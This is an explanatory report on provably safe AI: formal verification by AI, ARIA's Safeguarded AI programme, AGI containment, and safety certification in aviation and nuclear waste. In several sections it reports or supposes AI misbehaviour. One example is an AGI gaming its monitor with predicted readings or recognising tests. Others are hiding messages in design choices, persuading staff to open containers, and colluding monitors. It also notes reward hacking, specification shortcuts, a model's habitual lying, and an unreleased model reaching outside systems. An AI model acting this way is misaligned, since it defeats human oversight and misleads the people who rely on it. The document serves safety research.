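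A specification that nobody can change will go out of date. Tegmark and Omohundro would deal with change through meta-contracts, which are rules for changing other rules. A meta-contract might, for example, require a vote before anyone could alter what a synthesiser accepts. But safety would then depend on the judgement of the people making the changes, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect AGIs to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people.

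### When the first contradiction is the catastrophe

A safety guarantee could last only as long as its assumptions hold, rather than indefinitely. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, and handing control to a trustworthy backup if such signs appear. Operators could also certify the system for a limited period, after which it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless they verified it again. In one version of this, which Tegmark and Omohundro call "mortal AI", the hardware will not run a program after its expiry date.

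In the example of the tank with the stuck drain, the model predicts a level of 90 a minute after the drain should have opened, but the sensor reads 100. The tank is exactly full at that point, so a monitor can still prevent an overflow by shutting an emergency inlet valve at once. If the tank had held only 98 units, it would have overflowed before the first reading that contradicted the model.

A guarantee that expires depends instead on the assumption that whenever the model of the world fails, a warning will come early enough for the system to reach a safe state. This assumption also has to hold for as long as the system runs, but it is easier to defend because engineers don't have to foresee every way the model could be wrong. If the system controls a tank, for example, they can gain time by making the tank larger and taking readings more often.

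If reality contradicts the model once every ten years on average, and one contradiction in 1,000 is a catastrophe without warning, the risk of catastrophe is about 1 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is about 99 per cent, which many people would accept for an ordinary machine. But there is no chance of surviving for ever unless the operators learn enough from each contradiction to keep reducing the risk.

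The proof would also have to assume that a safe state exists. A DNA synthesiser can safely stop, but a self-driving car can't switch off its controller on a motorway, so Dalrymple and colleagues require a backup that can bring it to a safe stop. Shutting down an AGI may achieve little if it has already copied itself elsewhere or persuaded people to act for it.

Warnings are also less reliable. The first sign that a sequence was dangerous might be an outbreak months after the synthesiser made it. An AGI that understood its monitor could also produce the readings the model predicts while preparing something the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a deceptive system could recognise a test and pass it.

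Temporary certificates could therefore provide most of the protection of a permanent one for machines whose failures are small and visible at first. They don't meet Yampolskiy's demand in the case that worries him most, where the first evidence that the model is wrong is a disaster.

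## AI-written proofs and programmes that aim at narrower guarantees

Nobody has the world model needed to prove that an AI system will never hurt anyone. Proving properties of ordinary software mainly requires labour, in large amounts, and AI systems have started to do this work. Some researchers now hope to protect people from dangerous AI by proving many properties of ordinary software, without proving anything about an AGI.

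### Programs written from a specification

In "vericoding", a person writes a formal specification, and an AI system writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications in three languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, the AI system supplies hints such as invariants, and an automatic solver fills in the small steps of the proof. In Lean, the AI system must build the proof itself from commands. Verus verifies Rust programs, so its proofs must also deal with machine-level details, such as numbers too large to store.

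One group of tasks concerns arithmetic on numbers stored as lists of binary digits. For addition, the specification requires the output to contain only 0s and 1s and to represent the sum of the two inputs. It doesn't mention carrying, so the AI system has to devise a method and prove that it always works.

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models five attempts at each task, or ten for the binary arithmetic, and showed them any error messages after a failed attempt.

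| Language | Specifications collected | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model | Binary arithmetic solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 68% | 82% | 48% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 31% | 44% | 5% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 18% | 27% | 13% |

The percentages leave out 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, as well as specifications that failed a quality check. Combining the models' results is fair because a user can run all nine and let the checker reject the failures. But most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and success became less likely as solutions got longer.

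Results improved quickly on DafnyBench, an older benchmark of 782 programs with the proof hints removed. The task is to restore enough hints for the proof to go through. The best result rose from 68 per cent with a single model in June 2024 to 96 per cent with several models combined about a year later. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives 89 per cent for the best single model, and cautions that DafnyBench doesn't fully test the repair of specifications or proofs about large codebases.

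### Larger proofs in 2026

Researchers soon moved on to much larger proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a template and guidance but wrote none of the proof. In about 96 hours, the model wrote roughly 6,000 lines for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. They include the main theorem, that compilation preserves the meaning of every program that finishes running.

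In June, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, presented a proof about the borrow checker of the programming language Move. A borrow checker stops one part of a program from changing data that another part is still relying on. The work took 27 working days with help from AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. The agent also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. It proved all 318 lemmas in another collection, of which earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. But Iris is an established public library, so people had already worked out which lemmas to prove, and the model may have seen some of the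 original proofs in training.

In November, Google DeepMind announced the largest result. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system verified the core encryption code of the messaging app Signal in four weeks. Some of the theorems cover how well messages stay protected before and after an attacker temporarily gains access to a device. DeepMind claims that nobody had formally verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol before, with or without AI.

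Agents running Google's Gemini wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, 1.2 million of those lines concern the mathematics of the protocol, and 5.3 million connect it to machine code. Because the proof is about machine code, it doesn't depend on the compiler.

The proof doesn't cover the whole Signal app. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, it also assumes that the basic cryptographic components work. Google would not say how much the project cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), so outsiders can't properly compare it with seL4's 20 person-years. The team also had a head start, since the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind said there was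 a long way to go before the method could cover all the world's software.

All these proofs are about conventional code. They greatly weaken the objection that verification takes too much labour, but they don't make it easier to say what an AGI must never do.

### What people still have to read

None of these results requires anyone to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, as long as the proof checker works. But the checker doesn't establish that the theorem is the one people needed. For Signal, according to Libnanews, people have to rely on about 26,000 lines that specify the security properties and describe the machine. That is only 0.4 per cent of the length of the proof, but reading it at one line a minute would take about eleven working weeks. Proofs about other programs can reuse the description of the processor, so some of this work needs doing only once.

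DeepMind's experts reviewed every specification, ETV Bharat reports. Agents then audited the proof and picked out about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to recheck. This is a sensible way to find honest mistakes, but a hostile AI system could leave out the part that most needed attention, so people would have to choose for themselves what to inspect. Chaudhuri said the team didn't want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs without control, Infobae reports.

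### Meeting a specification without doing the job

Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input fixes this. But the specification still sets no time limit, so the program could try every possible ordering until it found the right one, which could take 2.4 quintillion attempts for 20 items.

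Bursuc and colleagues found weak specifications in their benchmark, and they also had to guard against ways of avoiding the proof altogether. The shortcuts they looked for included:

- Telling the checker to accept a step without proof.
- Replacing the requirement with "true", which every program satisfies.
- Copying a ready-made program out of the specification.

A script can stop most of this by rejecting certain commands and preventing changes to the specification. Bursuc and colleagues also prepared for a subtler trick, though no model tried it. A model could open a comment before the specification and close it afterwards, so that the checker would ignore the specification.

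A weak specification is much harder to catch, because the proof is valid. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each combination of language and source. They judged that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations. Where a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions, which Bursuc and colleagues considered correct because they met the specification.

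AI systems had written or translated many of these specifications, so careful engineers should write better ones. But a large system needs many specifications. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being too weak, a system with 100 specifications would have only about a 37 per cent chance of having no weak ones. Proofs that are easy to produce could leave people relying on far more specifications than they can read carefully. The models in the benchmark were also only attempting to complete a task, whereas a system pursuing a harmful goal would have a reason to search for the weakest specification.

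Engineers can test a specification by deliberately adding bugs to the program. If a program with a serious bug still passes verification, the specification must be too weak. Fonseca and colleagues exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification this way. DeepMind put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and in both cases AlphaProof Code proved that the altered version was insecure. This method tests only for faults that somebody thinks to introduce.

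The same weakness matters when developers use a checker to train AI. If they reward a model for passing tests, it may learn to pass them without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple argued that a trusted proof checker is much harder to cheat, because the program has to be correct in every case. But a model can still exploit differences between the specification and what people wanted. By 2026, Dalrymple was advising AI companies not to train models on rewards from automatic verifiers, according to the episode notes of The Cognitive Revolution. He blamed such training for the habitual lying he saw in OpenAI's o3.

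### ARIA's move from gatekeepers to cyber defence

Dalrymple made his 2025 argument while running Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024, relied on gatekeepers, verified components that let an AI system's output take effect only if a proof shows that the output meets the specification. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that ARIA wanted to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

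The programme had three parts, covering mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. According to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine learning part. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine research teams received funding to prepare applications. One team studied the supply of medicines by interviewing more than 80 people in the industry and building mathematical models of the supply chain.

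In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part before awarding the £18 million. Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would anyway soon develop many of the abilities the programme needed, and that ARIA would probably have found no team worth funding.

ARIA later dropped the next round of applications in the physical world as well. The programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, says the aim had been to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI to customers than a general-purpose chat service. The plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA concluded that rapid progress had ruled this out.

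Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new direction in May 2026. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models. She judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As proofs become easier to produce, she expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people find counterexamples and hidden assumptions in them.

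The turn to cybersecurity challenges Yampolskiy's claim that defenders must eventually lose because an attacker needs only one weakness. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from ARIA, argues that attackers have this advantage only because of how people currently build software. If a program is proven to behave only as specified, an attacker who can only send it data has no weakness left to find.

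ARIA limits this claim to attacks on the behaviour of code. It excludes attacks that deceive staff, tamper with supplies, exploit a badly configured system or read secrets from physical signals. ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. Preventing all of them would leave most of the cost of cyberattacks in place and give attackers more reason to use the other methods.

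ARIA's call offered £20 million to test whether AI can make formal verification practical. The proof of the CompCert compiler took about six person-years. Each ARIA team, typically two to four people, has six weeks to build and verify a component, with an average computing budget of up to £200,000 per cycle. An independent group with full access to the work then spends a week attacking the component, and the team spends another week reviewing the lessons. ARIA pays for the attackers because a specification may be incomplete, and the real system may not meet the proof's assumptions.

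ARIA has since chosen eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the call's timetable, the first projects were to start in September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027. The projects should provide better evidence than the benchmarks, because the attackers can look for faults in the specifications as well as the code.

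### Containing an AI that nobody has proved safe

Dalrymple, now an adviser to Safeguarded AI, told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that the programme never aimed to prove an AI system safe. He compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers use inside a containment vessel. The AI would stay in a secure container and produce software, engineering designs or small, single-purpose neural networks. People would release a product only after checking a proof about it.

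Dalrymple considers building a container that could hold an AI for 20 or 30 years the easy part. He has in mind the top level of a security scale from the research organisation RAND. Nobody can reach that level yet, but he expects companies to do so within a few years to protect themselves from espionage. However, containing an AI is a somewhat different problem from keeping thieves out, because the AI starts inside and people want to use its output.

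Using the AI safely is harder, because the AI might persuade someone to release it. Even a design that comes with a proof could carry a hidden message. Suppose the design of a protective mask has 1,000 details, each with two equally good options. The AI could encode 1,000 bits in its choices, enough for about 125 letters. In general, a choice among N acceptable answers can carry up to log₂ N bits.

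Dalrymple proposes making N equal to 1, so that the answer cannot carry a message. The specification would add perhaps 50 tiebreakers in order of priority, such as the smoothest shape and then the most uniform curvature, and the AI would have to prove that only one answer is best. It could then only give that answer or withhold it. Withholding it could still send one bit per problem. A delay could do the same, though the operators could counter that by releasing answers on a fixed schedule.

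A unique answer can still be unsafe. If the specification for a mask doesn't mention toxic materials, the best mask may be toxic. Dalrymple therefore limits the method to uses where people can reliably audit the definition of a hazard. Proving that an answer is the best can also be much harder than finding a good one. For example, a delivery company can plan good routes for its vans without being able to prove that no shorter routes exist.

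Dalrymple attributes 5 to 12 per cent of GDP to tasks with unique answers, which he called a lot, but far less than unrestricted AI could offer. Tegmark is more optimistic about how much people could gain without deploying the network itself. In *Provably Safe AI*, he conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, they will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into verified code. If so, people would lose less from this restriction over time, but nobody has shown this for a system close to AGI.

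### Why Dalrymple moved on

Dalrymple still thinks containment and narrow safety cases are technically feasible, but he objects to the original plan on political grounds. It assumed that every organisation with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use a safe method. He thinks that became unrealistic after Reuters reported, at the end of 2025, on a huge Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on chipmaking technology from the Dutch company ASML. He argues that, whether or not the effort succeeds, Chinese leaders have enough reason to expect success that a general slowdown no longer looks worthwhile to them. Many companies and governments also believe that racing serves their interests. He allows that a serious warning could change this.

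A technically feasible method can still arrive too late. In 2022, Dalrymple expected the research to take five to ten years, which meant finishing between 2027 and 2032. He now thinks a method for preventing the deployment of an extremely dangerous superintelligence would have to be ready already. The programme expects to have some useful modelling tools at the end of 2027.

Dalrymple now expects both dangerous and well-behaved AI systems, and wants the well-behaved ones to cooperate against the others. Verification would let them prove things to one another. This gives up much of the original plan's appeal, since containment was supposed to work even if every AI system was untrustworthy. His belief that many systems will behave well comes largely from his own conversations with them, and he admits that he can't transfer this evidence to anyone else. Ammann is more cautious, and still treats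 it as an open question whether people should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Protection while others take the risk

Several of Yampolskiy's premises do not apply to narrower guarantees. A released program does not have to rewrite itself, so one proof can cover it for as long as people use it. If the specification is wrong, people can usually repair or withdraw the program, so a single failure is not necessarily final.

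His argument is stronger when applied to the container. An escape might be irreversible, and the container would have to hold for as long as the AI ran, however much the AI changed. But the container can be small and fixed. In the HACMS trials, seL4 held back attackers who controlled the software next to it, though a superintelligence might find attacks that no human team would try. If a container had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, the risk of failure over 30 years would be about 3 per cent. That would be measurably safer than having no container, but the risk would still be very high if failure meant extinction.

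Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told Dalrymple that he struggled to see how a lot of small proofs would add up to safety for society as a whole. Dalrymple replied that most of the openings a rogue AI could use now are in computer systems, which people can defend. Biological attacks are harder to stop, but protective equipment and filtered buildings would help. These defences could plausibly reduce particular dangers, but they don't deal with an AI system that gains power by persuading people, or by doing useful work until they depend on it.

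A container also does not reduce the risk from AI systems outside it. Suppose ten organisations run AGIs. Nine use containers, and each of the nine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The tenth has no container and a 1 in 100 chance. The total risk is about 1.1 per cent a year, and making all nine containers perfect would reduce it only to 1 per cent. The chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe would rise from about 33 to 37 per cent.

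Verified defences could help more. If they blocked half the ways in which the uncontained AGI could cause a catastrophe, the total risk would fall to about 0.6 per cent a year. The best argument for ARIA's change of course is that a hospital or power company can install verified software without the cooperation of whoever runs the dangerous system. However, nobody knows what share of possible catastrophes such software could prevent. ARIA's figure of 30 to 40 per cent describes the cost of present-day cyberattacks, which may have little in common with what an AGI would do.

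Competition makes the tenth organisation hard to avoid. An organisation that limited its AI to tasks with unique answers would give up most of the economic value to rivals without that limit. The chips Tegmark and Omohundro propose would run only proved programs, so they could enforce a common rule, but only if nobody could get enough other chips. Dalrymple thinks the United States and China could still agree to restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations, since both could then keep competing. Such an agreement would reduce misuse by the public, but the vetted organisations could still run general AI systems without a container or a proof.

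## How long safety certificates last in other industries, and whether AGI could be handled the same way

Regulators already approve machines whose failure can kill hundreds of people, without proof that the machines will never fail. Two cases are especially relevant to AGI. Aviation regulators certify complex software that must almost never fail, and the US standards for a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada cover a million years.

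### Aircraft certificates without an expiry date

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate, which normally lasts until the holder gives it up or the FAA suspends or revokes it. Boeing's 737 still flies under a certificate from 1967, which the FAA has amended for each new version. Aviation already has open-ended certificates, but they guarantee much less than Yampolskiy demands.

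The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, defines a catastrophic failure as one that normally destroys the aircraft and kills several people. No single fault may cause such a failure. Each possible catastrophic failure must also be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the working life of all aircraft of that type. Its probability must be about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

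The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the limit for each type of fatal failure from a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems combined. If a large aircraft has about 100 ways to fail fatally, each must cause less than one accident in a billion hours.

An aircraft design can meet this target and still have accidents. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. A type of failure that just meets the target has about a 9 per cent chance of happening in that time. If all 100 possible types just met it, the expected number of accidents would be nine. For a widely used AGI, the same target would be far too lax. If 10 million copies ran day and night, and each had a one in a billion chance per hour of causing a catastrophe, there would be one about every four days.

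The FAA generally considers a calculated probability insufficient on its own, because the analysis behind it is uncertain. Ord and colleagues raised the same doubt about very small probabilities. With narrow exceptions, the FAA will not accept that any single fault is extremely improbable, so it requires a second line of defence, not just a better calculation.

Software needs different treatment because no feasible test can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems and lets manufacturers use "development assurance" instead. This is a disciplined process for checking that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. The process is stricter for systems whose failure would be more serious.

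DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets manufacturers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. They must justify the soundness of the method and the assumptions behind each proof. They must also still run some tests on the real hardware, so a proof is only part of the evidence for a certificate.

The approval process also continues after the aircraft enters service, which is known as continued airworthiness. Manufacturers and airlines report faults. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it issues an airworthiness directive, which may require inspections, repairs or limits on flying. An airline can't legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. The certificate can be open-ended because the FAA can change its terms at any time.

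### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

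The rule against single faults didn't prevent this because it covers only failures that the manufacturer classes as catastrophic. Boeing had put an unwanted activation of MCAS in a less serious class, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. MCAS did what its designers had specified, so a formal proof of its code might well have succeeded even though the assumption about pilots was wrong. The FAA still doesn't consider it feasible to quantify the chance of crew error.

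Regulators corrected the certificate only after two crashes. After the first, the FAA issued a directive reminding pilots how to respond. The agency also estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash.

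The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the nose rose too high. Congress changed the certification law that year, and the FAA followed one of the law's instructions in its 2024 guide by requiring manufacturers to document failures and pilots' response times clearly.

The delay after the first crash somewhat supports Yampolskiy's prediction that people will carry on after a small accident, but the grounding after the second counts against it. The correction also depended on investigators being able to work out the cause, from flight recorders and a design that engineers understood, and on airlines being able to park nearly 400 aircraft. An AGI's developers might not know why it failed, and nobody could ground a copy that had escaped or been stolen.

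### A million years at Yucca Mountain

The closest thing to an indefinite safety certificate is the one the US Department of Energy sought for Yucca Mountain. The department planned to seal spent nuclear fuel in tunnels there permanently. Nobody would need to maintain the site, so its safety case couldn't depend on later repairs.

The Environmental Protection Agency's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001), in the Code of Federal Regulations, originally limited radiation exposure to 15 millirems a year for 10,000 years. In 2004 a court rejected that period because the National Academy of Sciences had advised the agency to cover the time of greatest risk, which might come much later. The agency's 2008 rule of the same name kept the first limit and added one of 100 millirems a year from 10,000 years to a million. The standards never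 required zero exposure, though both limits are below the natural outdoor radiation in the nearby Amargosa Valley, which is about 110 millirems a year.

The department had to show that it met these limits by means of a performance assessment, a computer model of the site:

1. List everything that might affect the waste, such as earthquakes, corrosion and the flow of groundwater.
2. Leave out anything with a chance of less than 1 in 100 million a year, or that would make no significant difference.
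3. Simulate many possible futures, using a range of values for whatever is uncertain.
4. In each one, calculate the dose to an imaginary person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater, eats as people in the valley do today and drinks two litres of well water a day.
5. Compare the average dose with the limit.

A model can't predict a million years of history, so the EPA decided in advance how to treat much of what might change.

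| What might change | What the model had to assume |
|---|---|
| Society, human biology, knowledge and technology | No change from the date of the application |
| Climate after 10,000 years | More water flowing through the site, at rates the regulator sets |
| Volcanoes | Only eruptions that strike the store directly |
| Corrosion of the containers | A constant rate is acceptable |
| People digging into the site | One borehole, drilled for water with today's methods |

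Some of these rules use a policy decision in place of knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* explains that the National Academy of Sciences had found no scientific basis for predicting human behaviour thousands of years ahead, so the EPA told the Department of Energy not to attempt such predictions.

The model may leave out events with a yearly chance below 1 in 100 million. Over a million years, an event just under that cut-off has about a 1 per cent chance of happening, and the model may leave out several of them. Small differences in yearly probability also become large over that time. The EPA cites estimates of the yearly chance that a volcano will disrupt the store, from about 5 in 10 billion to 1 in a million. Over a million years, the lower figure gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 and the higher one about 63 per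 cent.

In a simplified EPA model, the gap between high and low estimates widened about a hundredfold between 10,000 years and the time of the highest dose. The agency said it was generally accepted that nobody can rely on engineered barriers indefinitely. It ended the period at exactly a million years partly to prevent endless argument about when the highest dose would come. As its standard of proof, it required a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, on the grounds that "absolute proof is impossible to attain".

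In the *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* (2014), the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that the design met the limits for the period after closure. But they advised against authorising construction because the Department of Energy had not secured the necessary land and water rights, according to two reports in Power Magazine. The department had already tried to withdraw its licence application in March 2010, after submitting it in June 2008, according to the NRC's *Knowledge Management Roadmap of the Regulatory Development and Safety Review*. Congress had made Yucca Mountain the only candidate site in 1987, so the department tried to abandon a million-year project after little more than two decades.

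Yucca Mountain shows that a regulator can define and assess a very long guarantee without demanding certainty. But the method depended on geological evidence of how the site had behaved over the previous two million years, and nobody has a comparable record for AGI. Unlike rock, an AGI might also look for ways around the barriers meant to contain it. Holding technology constant may be reasonable when assessing a waste store, but for an AGI it would exclude one of the main dangers, which is what the AGI itself might invent.

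### Would the first disaster be the last?

Both regimes can accept some error because humanity would survive it. A plane crash kills the people on board and some on the ground, and engineers then change other aircraft. A leak from Yucca Mountain would mostly harm people living nearby. Yampolskiy thinks AGI leaves no such room for error, because he expects damage to grow with capability. He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody had yet made a system safe even at its own level of ability, and he thought people had probably got every large language model to do something its developers didn't intend. If he is right, developers have had plenty of survivable failures to learn from and still haven't made a system safe.

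Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that researchers can safely test their methods only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone. In their view, the methods must then work on the first system strong enough to do so, because if they fail, nobody will be left to try again. Earlier practice helps only if its lessons still apply to the stronger system.

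Even if AI systems improve in small steps, and the first dangerous one closely resembles the last safe one, a small step can cross an important threshold. In a nuclear chain reaction, if each neutron produces 0.99 new ones on average, the reaction dies out. If each produces 1.01, there are about 21,000 times as many neutrons after 1,000 generations. An engineer who had seen only the weaker reaction might think the difference between 0.99 and 1.01 trivial.

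People have also gotten such a step right the first time with reactors. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in layers, measured the neutrons as it grew, and correctly predicted when the reaction would sustain itself. They had a theory that let them use measurements below that threshold to predict what would happen above it. AI researchers can measure how a system's abilities grow, but they have no comparable theory of when it will become able to defeat its safeguards, or of whether it will try.

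Other critics of the one-chance premise argue that a catastrophe would take time. An AGI would probably have to gain access to other computers, get money, recruit help and build something dangerous, and people might notice at any stage. If a plan had five steps and people had an even chance of noticing each one, the AGI would complete all five unnoticed about 3 per cent of the time. That figure would rise to about 77 per cent if the chance of noticing each step were 5 per cent.

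The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people's ability to detect trouble will keep up with AI's ability to hide it. A clumsy system would probably be caught early, and people could learn from that failure. A system that understood what people were looking for might wait until it could act without warning. The premise that one failure is final is most convincing for a single AGI far ahead of every other system, and much less convincing if many AI systems have similar abilities and can watch one another.

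### Three barriers and a shared cause

Barriers can also stop a failure from becoming a catastrophe. Suppose an AGI faces a monitor that reads its plans, a container that limits its access to the outside world, and people who must approve its actions. Each barrier fails to stop 1 dangerous attempt in 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all three is

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

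Three ordinary barriers together would reduce the chance of failure to one in a billion per attempt, the same figure that aviation uses per hour.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a shared cause that defeats all three. For example, the AGI might invent a harmless-sounding reason for its plan that satisfies the monitor and persuades the staff both to approve the plan and to open the container. The shared cause has a chance of 10⁻⁴, which leaves each barrier a 9 × 10⁻⁴ chance of failing on its own. The total is then

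10⁻⁴ + (9 × 10⁻⁴)³ ≈ 10⁻⁴,

or about 100,000 times the previous figure. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would make almost no difference. Even if the shared cause were as unlikely as 10⁻⁵, the lowest figure that assessors of British nuclear systems will credit, the risk would be 10,000 times what the simple multiplication gives.

Aircraft backups can also fail from a shared cause, and the FAA tells manufacturers to look for any event, such as a lightning strike, that could damage several of them at once. Lightning hits a shared weak point only by chance, but an AGI might study its barriers to find one. It could then get through every time using a weakness that only one random attempt in 10,000 would hit.

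The same problem limits what AI systems can achieve by checking one another, though the approach has advantages. AI monitors can read far more than people can, and they can keep up with other AI systems. Mutual checking also avoids part of Gumbau Mezquita's objection to chains of supervisors, because no system has to be perfectly reliable as long as they don't all fail together. An AGI planning something harmful would have to deceive or win over every system that could see it.

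However, developers train many of these systems on similar data with similar methods, and the monitors are often copies of one model. An argument that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, so 1,000 copies may provide little more protection than one. The systems might also cooperate against the people relying on them.

Combining barriers that fail for different reasons helps more. Nobody can talk a proof checker or a verified kernel into making an exception, while a human reviewer might notice a danger that the specification omits. This is a good reason to include formal verification among the barriers even if it can't certify the AGI. The barriers would still share some weaknesses. For example, their owner could switch them all off.

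### What AI developers offer in 2026

AI developers don't offer anything like a type certificate. They usually publish a system card with each new model, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safety test results. Some have begun to write safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries.

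An aviation safety case can draw on decades of service, known physics and, for some software, proofs. The safety case for a leading AI model rests mainly on tests of what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. These tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but they can't establish a failure rate as low as aviation's. An AI model, unlike an aircraft, may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

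Developers decide what to do with the results under policies they write themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes these policies as protocols for keeping risks at an acceptable level, and notes that developers may revise them as they learn more. That is sensible while the science is young, but a developer can also relax a policy when it becomes inconvenient. Boeing can't do this with the FAA's rules, because the FAA sets them.

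The timing of the safety check also matters, because an AI model might do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, whereas a new aircraft can't harm passengers until it carries them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. In September 2026 OpenAI also published a paper on safety cases for training, which address safety before a model is ready for use.

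During 2026 AI agents took a number of unauthorised actions, but people survived these failures and could respond to them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test, OpenAI tightened its controls on network access and permissions and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Like an airworthiness directive, these new restrictions followed a failure. But OpenAI chose them itself, whereas the FAA, not Boeing, decided to let the 737 MAX fly again.
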